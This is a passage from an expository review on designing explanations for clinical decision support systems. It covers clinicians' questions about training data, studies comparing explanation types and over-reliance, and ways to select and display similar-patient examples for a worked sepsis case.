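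A list of what clinicians need to know, if compiled from the literature on explanations, would easily miss bed availability, which also affects training examples. Suppose a CDSS shows three similar patients who all left intensive care on the fifth day. If two of them were well enough to leave on the third day but had to wait for a ward bed, the examples partly reflect the hospital's bed supply. A clinician on the unit would quickly think of this, but a developer looking at discharge dates might not.

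Staff in HIV care named other missing variables. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, asked 16 people at a South Carolina clinic, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers, to think aloud while using a mock-up. The mock-up showed three invented patients and their risk of viral failure, when treatment no longer controls the virus. Participants looked first for the amount of virus in the blood and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks. They said that a good prediction also required information on housing, insurance and family support, because a patient without a home may have nowhere to receive medication.

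Participants also asked about the data when they read a particular patient's screen. One saw an entry for injecting drug use and asked which year it came from. Another asked how the developers had defined viral failure. The paediatricians had rated a prepared list, so they had less opportunity to ask such questions.

Wu and colleagues found that HIV staff mostly wanted an explanation when the AI's assessment differed from their own. One said they would probably not click for more if the two matched. The paediatricians' ratings barely depended on agreement, but they were rating how important it was to be able to ask for an explanation, whereas the HIV staff described when they would ask. A designer can satisfy both groups by keeping the explanation one click away in every case, though clinicians are unlikely to open it when they and the AI make the same mistake. Some of the HIV staff also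 wanted an explanation to see which cause of the risk they could do something about, such as a lack of transport.

Drafts can also reveal misunderstandings. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that predicts sudden worsening of heart failure from seven blood values. Each participant saw three explanations of the same prediction: a bar chart of feature attributions, a table of counterfactuals, and a short rule based on two of the blood values. Twelve of the 15 ranked the bar chart first, and ten ranked the rule last.

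Each of the three rows in the counterfactual table described a separate change that would lower the predicted risk, but six participants at first took the rows for one patient's readings over time. Asking participants to rate the importance of "counterfactuals" would not have revealed this. A row of similar patients could cause the same confusion, particularly if their readings look like one patient's gradual recovery. Eight participants wanted a combination of explanations, and one suggested showing the bar chart by default and making the counterfactuals available with a click. The intensive care staff in Bristol had also asked for a short summary with further detail on demand. Haas and colleagues did not show any past patients, so we cannot infer from their ranking whether cardiologists would like them.

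### What clinicians ask about the training data

The most direct evidence on what clinicians want to know about training data comes from the Netherlands, where Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in 2024 for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Most of the clinicians wanted to compare their patient with the patients in the model's training data. Röber and colleagues had likewise found that users wanted background information about a model as well as its predictions and explanations.

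The clinicians first asked in general terms where the data came from. Their questions became more specific when the interviewer showed them three forms of model documentation, filled in for an example model. One form had an entry on class imbalance, meaning that some outcomes or groups are much more common in the data than others. The clinicians found the wording too technical but recognised that the imbalance mattered. One asked whether a model trained only on cancer patients at stage N1, with limited spread to the lymph nodes, would suit a patient at stage N2. The clinicians also wanted to know who had been left out, and they noticed that another form did not give the number of patients.

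Mingels and colleagues interviewed AI experts as well as clinicians because the clinicians' limited knowledge of AI may have kept them from expressing all their needs. The experts brought up class imbalance before they saw any of the forms. But they cannot replace clinicians, since several said they struggled to define a model's limitations and biases with only a developer's background.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 16 interviews and concluded that clinicians cared more about how to act on an output than about how the model works inside. They wanted to know where the system stops being applicable and how much weight to give it against their own judgement. The AI experts emphasised performance metrics and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training). The reanalysis also found that no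 single set of information would suit every clinician.

The two papers are compatible, because clinicians want facts about the training data to help them decide how much to rely on a prediction. A doctor who reads "The median age was 64" still has to work out what that means for a patient of 91. If she instead reads "The data include almost no patients over 90, so this estimate is uncertain", she has a reason to rely more on her own examination.

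The reanalysis also describes clinicians changing the inputs to see how the output responds. One said they would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old. This is a sensible attempt to account for fitness, which is not one of the model's inputs, but the result is an estimate for a 70-year-old with the same other readings. Whether that estimate fits the 80-year-old depends on the patients in the training data, and the clinician has no information about them. A designer who lets clinicians change the inputs of a working prototype can discover such workarounds, and then decide whether the model needs a measure of fitness.

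### Questions that expose missing knowledge

In interviews, it is better to show clinicians a prediction with its examples and ask what they believe about the data than to ask what they would like to know about it. Asking what they would like to know only reveals gaps they have already noticed. The questions below take this approach, using the case of the woman on the surgical ward.

| Question for the clinician | What the answer can expose |
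|---|---|
| Which patients do you think the model learned from? | She assumes they came from her own hospital or ward |
| Which patients were left out? | She has not considered exclusions, such as patients receiving comfort care only |
| Of every 100 patients in the training data, how many had sepsis? | She assumes the same rate as on her ward |
| How did someone decide that this past patient had sepsis? | She assumes that a specialist made the diagnosis, when a rule about antibiotics and cultures did |
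| When did staff record these readings? | She takes an old entry for a current one |
| What would make this case a bad comparison? | She names something that the software does not use, such as the source of infection |
| What can you see at the bedside that is not in the record? | The model lacks a variable that she considers essential |
| How did these three patients affect the score? | She believes the system calculated the score from them, when a separate search found them |

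The interviewer should write down the clinician's answers before giving her the correct ones, and then ask whether she would still judge the prediction the same way. For instance, if seven neighbours out of ten suggest a 70% risk of sepsis, but sepsis was ten times as common in the training data as on her ward, the estimate should fall to about 11%. A fact that changes her judgement this much should appear next to the examples. If learning who was excluded from the data wouldn't change her judgement of any patient she is likely to see, that information can be hidden until she clicks for it.

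The designer needs the correct answers before the interview, and finding them may be harder than the interview itself. Clinicians can help check them. For example, in Haas and colleagues' data, a patient counted as having worsened if this was noted in the medical record and the patient had received furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. A cardiologist could say whether this rule would miss patients who worsened but received a different drug.

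### Limits of asking

These studies are small, with 6 to 16 participants each, and most recruited their participants through personal contacts. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians and eight took part; those interested in AI may have been more willing to do so. Clark and colleagues interviewed no consultants (senior doctors).

Small samples are better for discovering needs than for measuring how common they are. If one clinician in five would mention a particular need, the chance that it comes up at least once is 74% among six people (1 − 0.8⁶) and 96% among 15. Haas and colleagues found no substantially new themes after their thirteenth interview. Percentages from samples this small are much less certain. Even if the six paediatricians had been a random sample, their unanimous answers would be compatible with as few as 54% of all paediatricians agreeing. If the 15 cardiovascular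 staff had been a random sample, the 12 who preferred the bar chart would be compatible with 52% to 96% of all such staff preferring it.

Ratings are also a poor way to rank information, because clinicians rate nearly everything as important. When the paediatricians rated information from a CDSS, 80% of the median scores were above the midpoint of the scale, and every item received a 5 from at least one person. Their ratings differed by an average of 0.85 points between the two rounds. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues consider this fairly consistent, but when most scores lie between 3 and 5, a shift of that size can easily reorder the list. Asking clinicians to choose three items for the main screen would make them prioritise. Showing everything is risky, since Schoonderwoerd and colleagues cite work by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) linking overly detailed explanations to over-reliance.

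None of these studies measured whether the information clinicians preferred led to better decisions, and clinicians may approve of a display that they would misread on their own. Of Haas and colleagues' 15 participants, 12 said the counterfactual table helped them understand the prediction and six had at first misread it, so at least three did both. An interviewer was in the room to correct them, but a doctor using the table on a night shift would not have that help.

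## Choosing the kind of explanation

Clinicians can like a display that they have misread, so their preferences alone cannot settle which kind of explanation to use. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify whether the AI's answer is correct. A box drawn around a suspected fracture on an X-ray makes this possible. A radiologist who overlooked the fracture will often recognise it when she looks inside the box, and if she sees healthy bone there, she has a reason to reject the diagnosis.

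Predictions about the future are harder to verify. Nothing on the sepsis screen shows whether the woman on the surgical ward will have sepsis tomorrow, so the doctor can check only the readings and reasons behind the prediction. A false reading or an implausible reason gives the doctor grounds for doubt, but the prediction can still be wrong if the doctor finds neither. Fok and Weld's test is therefore easier to meet for interpreting images than for forecasting.

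Even for a forecast, a designer can ask whether a clinician would check the explanation against the patient's own record, medical knowledge, published evidence or the model's training data. Clinicians can use the first three, but they usually don't know enough about the training data to check an explanation against it.

### The patient's own record

A team in Norway arrived at a checkable explanation by trial and error. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed the team for 18 months as it developed a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need but got no useful answers. They then showed three clinicians the system's predictions without explanations and waited for questions. To protect the infants, they revealed each prediction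 only after the clinicians had decided on further care.

For the second infant, the system estimated a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video. The developers also watched one of the three clinicians settle a disagreement about an infant by replaying a ten-second clip until the other two saw the sign she had noticed. The developers then built a graph of the estimated risk for every five seconds of video, so that clinicians could find and rewatch the high-risk stretches.

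The third infant's graph rose in the last 30 seconds. The clinicians rewatched that part and saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs. They could judge this without knowing anything about the infants in the training videos.

The hardest case was the eighth infant. The clinicians had judged the infant's risk of cerebral palsy to be low, but the system then put it at 76%. The graph prompted them to rewatch the video and assess the infant's movements further. The infant did poorly on that assessment, and although the clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, they decided to follow the child more closely. Clinicians can rarely diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence before a child is one or two, so nobody yet knew whether the system's prediction was a false alarm.

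People may not check an image even when they can. In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. The others saw a typical training image of that diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the patient's X-ray similar to it. When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis in 93% of cases with boxes and 85% with typical images. When it was wrong, they were correct in only 24% of cases with boxes and 26% with typical images, not a significant difference. Physicians who saw boxes also adopted the advice more readily, whether it was right or wrong. Every physician saw an explanation, so the study did not test whether boxes are better than no explanation.

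For a prediction from laboratory results and vital signs, a feature attribution allows a narrower check. The doctor can confirm the readings it ranks highest, but not the ranking itself, which depends on the patients the software uses for comparison. Suppose a model adds 0.05 to its risk score for each extra heartbeat per minute and 1 for each extra mmol/L of lactate. Which reading ranks higher then depends on how far the patient's heart rate and lactate are from those of the comparison patients.

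| Compared with | Contribution of heart rate (112) | Contribution of lactate (2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A typical ward patient (heart rate 80, lactate 1.2) | 0.05 × 32 = 1.6 | 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 |
| A typical intensive care patient (heart rate 104, lactate 1.6) | 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |

Heart rate ranks first in one row and lactate in the other for the same patient and model. Both rankings are correct, but they answer slightly different questions.

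Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia about disagreements between explanation methods. Their system predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score. The researchers showed the clinicians alerts for two patients, each with the three main factors according to two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method gave the top rank to the vital sign that set off the alarm, while the second left it out of its three factors. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

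The clinicians were largely untroubled, as long as the alerts were accurate. One senior nurse said that even with a poor explanation, it was up to staff to find out what was wrong with the patient. Twelve of the 14 saw the explanation as a prompt to review the patient, to be weighed with everything else they knew. However, both alerts in the exercise were correct. When an alert is false, an explanation that makes no sense may be the first sign of the error, and a clinician who has learned to ignore explanations would miss it. Three participants also thought that ambiguous factors could confuse them, which is a reason to show one well-tested method instead of two that conflict.

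The Australian clinicians also wanted explanations to include trends in breathing rate or blood pressure, which they could act on. They found length of stay less useful because they already knew that patients who stay longer face more complications.

### Medical knowledge

A counterfactual explanation often contains a threshold that clinicians can compare with what they know. For the doctoral thesis *C-XAI*, Naiseh (2021) tested counterfactuals and three other kinds of explanation with 41 UK doctors and pharmacists who check prescriptions. The study later appeared in a journal as Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*. A mock-up clinical decision support system recommended confirming or rejecting each prescription. In one counterfactual, the system rejected a prescription because the patient's platelet count was 60, and would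 have confirmed it at 75 or above. A pharmacist can check that threshold against the minimum count in the treatment protocol without knowing which patients the model learned from.

After each prescription, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they could understand how the system behaved. The average was 3.6 with counterfactuals, 3.4 with similar patients, 2.4 with feature attributions, 2.2 with whole-model descriptions, and 2.0 with no explanation. Comments from the interviews may explain the low scores for feature attributions and whole-model descriptions. One participant did not know what it meant for a patient's age to have a 35% influence on the decision. Another saw a blood test at the top of the whole-model description and wondered whether to screen prescriptions on that test alone.

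Counterfactuals fail when the change they describe cannot happen. *Explainable recommendation*, a research protocol for related work with medical practitioners, points out that a counterfactual might require the doctor to change the patient's age. Naiseh's participants noticed that an explanation that altered one blood value and kept everything else fixed could describe a patient who would never exist, since blood values tend to change together. Such an explanation also left out any risk that came with the change.

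Written rationales give clinicians several reasons they can check, in a familiar form. Of the 32 clinicians in Hou and Wang's survey, 15 ranked rationales first among four kinds of explanation, and 12 preferred feature attribution, which highlighted influential words in the admission note. Eighteen said the rationales increased their confidence. But Hou and Wang screened out explanations with obvious mistakes, so the survey measured how clinicians respond to rationales that look right.

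Nobody ranked attention-based highlighting first. This method highlighted words according to the predictive model's attention weights, which control how much each word counts inside the network. Twenty-one clinicians complained that it highlighted irrelevant words, such as "of" and "with". Clinicians most liked the explanation from GPT-4, which took no part in the prediction, and found the attention-based highlights least reasonable, even though these came from the model that made the prediction. Attention weights may also describe a model's reasoning poorly, but a designer who follows clinicians' preferences would replace evidence about the model with a plausible argument for its answer. Fluent AI-written text can persuade readers even when it is wrong.

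### Published evidence

Clinicians often support a suggestion to a colleague by citing a study. Qian Yang and colleagues built a clinical decision support system around this habit, described in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023). Their prototype used the language model GPT-3 to draw evidence from the literature on whether the AI's suggestion was robust and applied to the patient, rather than explaining how the model worked. Clinicians from three disease areas tried it, and the researchers considered the approach promising.

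A published trial is much easier to judge than a training example because its authors normally report who took part, whom they excluded and how they defined the outcome. The doctor lacks these facts about the three past patients on the sepsis screen. With a trial, she can work out whether results from patients under 65 apply to a woman of 71.

Some clinicians ask for such sources unprompted. One of Naiseh's participants said a reliable explanation should draw on several medical sources, and another wanted to be sure the system took account of newly recognised treatments. In Hou and Wang's survey, a clinician suggested that written rationales cite evidence-based protocols.

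The literature can support a treatment in general, but it cannot show how a model reached its prediction. No paper is likely to confirm a 60% risk of sepsis for one patient over the next 24 hours. If the software retrieves only studies that agree with the model, the doctor will see support for every prediction, including the wrong ones. Reading studies takes time, so links to them suit treatment planning better than urgent alerts.

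### The training data

Examples of similar patients are the hardest kind of explanation to check, because clinicians seldom know how the software chose them. Naiseh interviewed 16 of the 41 practitioners. One said that examples would help with questions about a patient's prognosis and treatment. Another found them close to clinical practice but "not a proper explanation", and expected to see a causal link between the patient and the recommendation. This practitioner also wondered how the machine defined similarity. A third wanted to choose which variables the software used to match patients.

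The ratings fit these comments. Showing similar patients made the system seem easier to understand, but participants rated its knowledge and accuracy at 2.9 out of 5, the same as with no explanation. With counterfactuals, they rated these at 3.5.

In Hou and Wang's study, clinicians liked explanations based on similar patients least for use in real clinical settings. But more clinicians said these explanations increased their trust than said so of either kind of highlighting, and seven saw practical uses for them, mostly in diagnosis and planning treatment. Hou and Wang suggest combining written rationales with past cases to give the reasons some evidence. This would work if clinicians could judge the cases, but three cases they cannot judge may make a weak rationale look better supported. Examples can raise trust outside medicine too. *How do visual explanations foster end users' appropriate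 trust in machine learning?* (2020) found that every version of an example-based display did so among its 33 participants.

Prototypes require less knowledge of the data, since a doctor can use her medical training to judge whether a supposedly typical case of sepsis is typical. They help less when her patient is unusual. The woman on the surgical ward, for example, may have sepsis without the fever and pneumonia of the textbook case. According to research cited in *Explainable recommendation*, prototypes can lead people to over-generalise and work best when the training data are clean, which is rare in practice.

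### When the recommendation is wrong

Any of these explanations is worth using only if it helps clinicians reject bad advice. Naiseh designed the prescription study to test whether they do. Each participant judged ten invented prescriptions, two with each of the four kinds of explanation and two with none. In each pair, one recommendation was right and one was wrong.

The thesis gives the share of recommendations that participants followed (agreement) and the share of their decisions that were correct (accuracy). Because exactly half of the recommendations were wrong, we can work out how often participants followed each sort:

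followed when right = agreement + accuracy − 50%

followed when wrong = agreement − accuracy + 50%

With similar patients, agreement was 68% and accuracy was 72%. Participants therefore followed 90% of the right recommendations (68 + 72 − 50) and 46% of the wrong ones (68 − 72 + 50).

| Explanation | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 60% |
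| Counterfactual | 93% | 46% | 73% |
| Similar patients | 90% | 46% | 72% |
| Feature attribution | 90% | 49% | 71% |
| Whole-model description | 93% | 49% | 72% |

All four kinds of explanation led practitioners to accept far more of the good advice, but none helped them reject the bad advice. The kinds differed by at most two correct decisions out of 82. Practitioners understood counterfactuals much better than feature attributions, yet they decided about equally well with both.

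Naiseh concludes that the explanations encouraged over-reliance. The table only weakly supports this, because the rise in following wrong recommendations, from 40% to between 46% and 49%, was not statistically significant. But with 41 wrong recommendations per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase. The large fall in under-reliance is a benefit, and it would matter more in a hospital whose system was right more than half the time.

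People without medical knowledge gained less. In van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues' *Evaluating XAI* (2021), members of the public imagined having type 1 diabetes and chose insulin doses with advice from a system. Some saw a rule that stated the threshold behind the advice. Others saw two past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had proved correct. A control group saw no explanation.

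A first experiment tested whether 45 people understood the system. Those who saw rules were better than the control group at naming the factor that had decided the advice, but those who saw examples were not. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved people's predictions of the system's advice in new situations.

In a second experiment, with another 45 people, the researchers gave the system some wrong thresholds. For example, it lowered the dose only when more than 20 minutes of exercise were planned, although the correct threshold was 17 minutes. A rule that stated the 20-minute threshold would have shown the mistake to anyone who knew the correct one. These participants could learn about such mistakes only from feedback on 18 practice decisions, a third of which came with wrong advice.

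In the 30 decisions that followed, both explanation groups took the advice significantly more often than the control group, but they were not significantly more accurate. The increase in taking advice was borderline for rules (p = 0.049) and depended on leaving out one participant, while the increase for examples was clearer (p < 0.001). The example display always included a past success for the same advice, even when the current advice was wrong, which may be why it was persuasive. Participants' confidence that they could tell good advice from bad was unrelated to how well they did.

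Medical knowledge may explain why practitioners became more accurate in one study and the public did not in the other, but the studies also differed in their tasks and in how often the advice was wrong.

Tim Miller, a computer scientist whose work Sporsem and colleagues build on, blames results like these on systems that recommend one answer and then justify it. His alternative, which he calls Evaluative AI, offers evidence for and against several possible answers and leaves the choice to the user. For a skin lesion, it might rule out unlikely conditions and then list the evidence for and against each of three plausible ones. This takes more effort, so it is better suited to slow, serious decisions than to quick, minor ones. The cerebral palsy graph follows this approach only in part, because it still shows clinicians one overall risk.

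Listing several possibilities does not always help. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists received advice from a large language model in different formats. They performed best with step-by-step reasoning. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the advice came as a differential diagnosis, the list of possible conditions that doctors routinely write. This familiar format may have put them at ease, while the step-by-step reasoning gave them more claims to check. Designers who adopt Miller's proposal should keep its evidence against each option, which an ordinary differential diagnosis lacks.

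### Deciding what to show

Sometimes the best choice is to show no explanation. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study thought explanations were often unnecessary for routine decisions, such as allocating beds or ordering standard blood tests, and many wanted them to be optional. They expected junior staff to need explanations more than senior staff, and everyone to need them less once a system had proved reliable. An explanation that nobody has time to check also wastes screen space. But practitioners in Naiseh's study rejected about 40% of the correct recommendations when they had no explanation, so designers should look for a checkable explanation before deciding to show none.

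| What the clinician can do in the time available | What to show | When to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Look again at an image or a recording | The regions or moments behind the prediction | The marks do not come from the model's own output |
| Confirm a reading or examine the patient | A feature attribution with a few readings and their trends | The ranking changes with the explanation method |
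| Compare a threshold with a protocol | A counterfactual or a rule | The change is impossible, such as a lower age |
| Read and assess clinical reasons | A written rationale that names the model that wrote it | Nobody has tested it with wrong predictions |
| Read published studies | Links to evidence for and against the recommendation | The search finds only studies that agree |
| Judge how the software chose past patients and who labelled them | Similar patients from the training data | The display cannot supply those facts |
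| None of these, or the decision is routine | The prediction and the system's accuracy, with no explanation | A checkable explanation is available and the decision is serious |

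## Selecting and displaying examples so that clinicians can check them

A designer who wants to show similar patients must decide which ones the software retrieves, how many it displays, and what the doctor can see about each. These choices can make the same training data look like strong or weak evidence of sepsis.

### From a trained network to a list of neighbours

For a neural network, the software runs every training patient through the trained model and saves each patient's embedding, usually the output of one of the last layers. When a new patient arrives, it computes her embedding in the same way and measures its distance from each saved one. It then selects the *k* nearest patients, where the designer chooses *k*.

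A larger *k* gives a more precise estimate but includes less similar patients. If 7 of 10 neighbours had sepsis, the plausible range for the true share is 35–93%. If 35 of 50 did, the range narrows to 55–82%, but the fiftieth neighbour may have little in common with the first.

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for classifying single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG). The researchers trained a network on 81,123 heartbeats, represented each heartbeat as an embedding of 32 numbers, and retrieved the 50 nearest neighbours of each new one. The system predicted the most common type among those 50, so the neighbours fully determined the prediction.

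If a network makes the prediction and the neighbours only explain it, the neighbours can conflict with the prediction. The software can check for these conflicts and should show them on screen, because they are a reason to examine the patient again.

### Keeping neighbours with every outcome

Suppose the software retrieves these ten neighbours for the 71-year-old woman on the surgical ward, who has a heart rate of 112, a respiratory rate of 24 and a lactate of 2.4 mmol/L. The list is invented, and its distances use only age and these three readings so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. The software divides each difference by the standard deviation for that variable: 15 years, 20 heartbeats per minute, 5 breaths per minute and 1.0 mmol/L.

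| Distance | Age | Reason for admission | Heart rate | Breaths | Lactate | Sepsis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 70 | Hip fracture | 110 | 24 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 0.27 | 73 | Bowel surgery | 113 | 23 | 2.3 | No |
| 0.35 | 69 | Bowel surgery | 109 | 25 | 2.2 | No |
| 0.42 | 74 | Bowel surgery | 111 | 23 | 2.7 | No |
| 0.51 | 68 | Bowel surgery | 115 | 22 | 2.6 | Yes |
| 0.57 | 74 | Pneumonia | 108 | 26 | 2.1 | Yes |
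| 0.63 | 66 | Pneumonia | 118 | 26 | 2.6 | Yes |
| 0.69 | 78 | Pneumonia | 106 | 26 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 0.78 | 65 | Urinary infection | 120 | 25 | 2.9 | Yes |
| 0.94 | 77 | Bowel surgery | 121 | 27 | 2.8 | Yes |

If the software shows only patients whose outcome matches the prediction, as Hou and Wang's did, the doctor sees seven patients, all of whom developed sepsis. If the display has room for only three, she sees the three from the original sepsis screen, who had a hip fracture, bowel surgery and pneumonia respectively. Either way, the filter hides three of the four nearest neighbours. All three had bowel surgery, like her patient, and none developed sepsis.

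Among the five neighbours who had bowel surgery, only two developed sepsis. Five patients are far too few to estimate a risk, since two out of five is compatible with a true share anywhere from 5% to 85%. But the full list, unlike the filtered one, lets the doctor ask whether the three who stayed well had a fast heart rate for some other reason, such as pain or fluid loss, and whether the same could be true of her patient.

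A small screen can still show that similar patients had different outcomes. It could display the two nearest patients with sepsis and the two nearest without, below the text "7 of the 10 nearest patients had sepsis". Without that count, two patients of each kind would suggest an even chance. The count also needs a note on how common sepsis was in the training data and on the ward, so that the doctor does not read it as a 70% risk.

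Clinicians already look for contrasting cases. According to *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025), the designers of CheXplain, a system for reading chest X-rays, included contrasting images because physicians said they commonly compared normal and abnormal X-rays. Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, told Cai, Reif and colleagues that they wanted similar-looking images with different diagnoses (*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, 2019). One described this as a safety net for asking "what else could this look like?"

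An experiment outside medicine supports showing examples from more than one class. In *PCNN* (2023), 60 people judged whether an image classifier's answer was correct. Some saw neighbours only from the classifier's chosen class, while others saw one neighbour from each of its most probable classes. The second display reduced over-reliance and raised participants' accuracy by almost 10 percentage points.

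### Showing how near and how different the neighbours are

Suresh and colleagues considered placing each neighbour at its true distance from the patient's heartbeat, but chose to show only the order of the neighbours by distance. Clinicians can't interpret distances between embeddings, and in early versions the neighbours often formed clusters too dense to select from.

The order of the cases alone does not show how similar they are to the patient, because even a very unusual patient has a nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour of a 97-year-old woman might be 80 and have quite different readings, but would still come first. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) raises the related problem that people cannot easily check that a case is the nearest one without access to the whole collection. As an alternative, it discusses counting a case as relevant only if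 its distance falls below a fixed threshold.

A threshold lets the software report when no past patient is similar enough. The software can also express the distance as a comparison, such as "This patient's neighbours are further away than those of 95% of patients in the data." The doctor then knows that the training data include few patients like hers, even if she cannot interpret the distance itself.

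The clinician also needs to see how each neighbour differs from her patient. For records like those in the sepsis example, the simplest solution is a table that lists the same variables, in the same units and order, for every patient. It should include facts she would use to reject a comparison, such as the source of infection, the number of days since surgery and when antibiotics started, even if the model didn't use them. The table should mark any variables the model didn't use, and label values the developers filled in so that she doesn't mistake them for measurements.

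*MED-COPILOT* describes a display for long written records that highlights symptoms, diagnoses and other conditions according to how closely they match the description of the current patient. This makes a long record quicker to search, but it draws attention to what the patients share. A second colour marking the differences would be at least as useful to a doctor deciding whether a past patient is relevant.

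### Comparing heartbeats

Doctors can compare heartbeats directly because each is drawn as a line on a graph. In Suresh and colleagues' display, a bar chart counts the 50 neighbours by type: normal, supraventricular (an early beat that starts above the heart's lower chambers), ventricular (one that starts within them), or fusion (a mixture of a normal and a ventricular beat). A row of 50 dots beside the chart is coloured by type and ordered by similarity. The display draws the five nearest heartbeats on top of one another, and the user can select dots to see others. The traces look almost like a single line when the neighbours agree and like a tangle when they don't.

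An editor lets users stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the patient's heartbeat. After each change, a new row of neighbours appears below the old one, with lines linking the heartbeats that appear in both rows.

Eleven physicians and three medical students tested the design, thinking aloud as they classified 12 heartbeats with each of three displays. Four of every 12 predictions were wrong. One display used feature attribution, highlighting the parts of the heartbeat that contributed most to the prediction, and gave the model's probability. Another showed the neighbours, and the third showed the neighbours and the editor.

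| Display | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 64% | 73% |
| Neighbours | 70% | 48% |
| Neighbours and editor | 67% | 50% |

With the feature attribution, participants accepted wrong predictions slightly more often than right ones. Seven of the 14 leaned towards the correct answer and then talked themselves out of it. One began to say that a heartbeat was abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and found features to justify the model's answer.

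Participants could use the neighbours to question the prediction. In one case, most of the neighbours were normal, so the model predicted a normal heartbeat. A participant noticed that the normal neighbours had a P-wave, a small bump that appears when the upper chambers of the heart activate. The patient's heartbeat had none, and neither did the supraventricular neighbours. The participant correctly chose supraventricular. They could not have made this comparison if the display had shown only neighbours that agreed with the prediction.

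Participants could also distinguish a difficult heartbeat from a failure of the model. One saw that a fusion beat had ventricular neighbours and found this reasonable, since a fusion beat is partly ventricular. All the participants gave the prediction less weight when the overlaid traces had little in common.

These results are promising, but each percentage for wrong predictions comes from only 56 judgements, and the paper reports no significance test for the differences. Participants who did not accept a wrong prediction often wanted more information before answering, so lower agreement does not mean they found the right diagnosis. Thinking aloud may also have made them more careful than they would be at work, although they thought aloud with every display.

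This result is more encouraging than that of Naiseh's prescription study, where showing similar patients did not help practitioners reject wrong recommendations. This may be because a physician can compare the shapes of 50 heartbeats almost at a glance, while a patient's medical history takes longer to read and leaves more out. A sepsis display is more like the prescription study in this respect.

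Participants using the heartbeat display still lacked some facts about the data. Supraventricular beats made up only 2.7% of the training examples, and the network classified 70.5% of them correctly, compared with 98.3% of heartbeats overall. When the software could not find enough good matches for such a beat, the neighbours looked wrong. Participants did not suspect that the type was rare in the data, but they understood once the researchers told them.

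Some neighbours also looked alike but had different labels. The people who labelled the heartbeats had seen the beats before and after each one, but the display showed each beat alone. One participant asked why some abnormal-looking heartbeats had been labelled normal, but the display did not show enough to explain the labels.

The editor helped some participants test their ideas. One thought that the model had classified a heartbeat as ventricular because the beat was narrow. When the participant stretched the beat, its neighbours became mostly normal, as expected. This result matched the participant's theory but did not show that the theory or the diagnosis was correct. The medical students often did not know what to test. Agreement with wrong predictions was almost the same with and without the editor, so the editor is a lower priority than a good display of neighbours.

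### Letting clinicians redefine similarity

Even specialists disagree about which cases are similar. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval* (2024), two radiologists rated the five chest scans that a search tool ranked as most similar to each of 50 patients' scans. One radiologist found 53% of them similar and the other 76%. Their scores agreed only moderately, so no fixed measure of similarity could have satisfied both.

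Schoonderwoerd and colleagues' pattern for comparing cases lets clinicians set their own measure of similarity. It uses *parallel coordinates*, a chart with a vertical axis for each variable and a line across all the axes for each patient. On the sepsis screen, the axes might be age, heart rate, breathing rate and lactate. A thick line would represent the current patient, and thinner lines would represent past patients, each with their outcome.

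A grey rectangle on each axis marks the range of values that counts as similar. The software sets the initial ranges and hides every patient who falls outside even one of them. The doctor can drag the edges of a rectangle, add or reorder variables, and choose which diagnoses to show. If she thinks lactate matters more than age, she can narrow the lactate range and widen the age range.

Clinicians can then see exactly how similarity is defined, but the patients within the ranges may not be the ones that the network represents as similar. All six paediatricians agreed that the design helped them understand how the system worked, and it was one of the two designs they rated highest for judging when to trust the system. But they saw only a picture of the design in a booklet, so the study does not show what clinicians do when they can move the ranges.

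Clinicians who can filter the examples could easily shift the results towards the answer they expect. In the sepsis example, keeping only the neighbours with at least 24 breaths per minute reduces the ten to seven, six of whom had sepsis. Keeping only those who had bowel surgery leaves five, two of whom had sepsis. Both filters are medically reasonable, and a doctor who tries several can stop when she likes the result. The display should therefore show the original count beside the new one, and search for more patients when a filter leaves only a handful.

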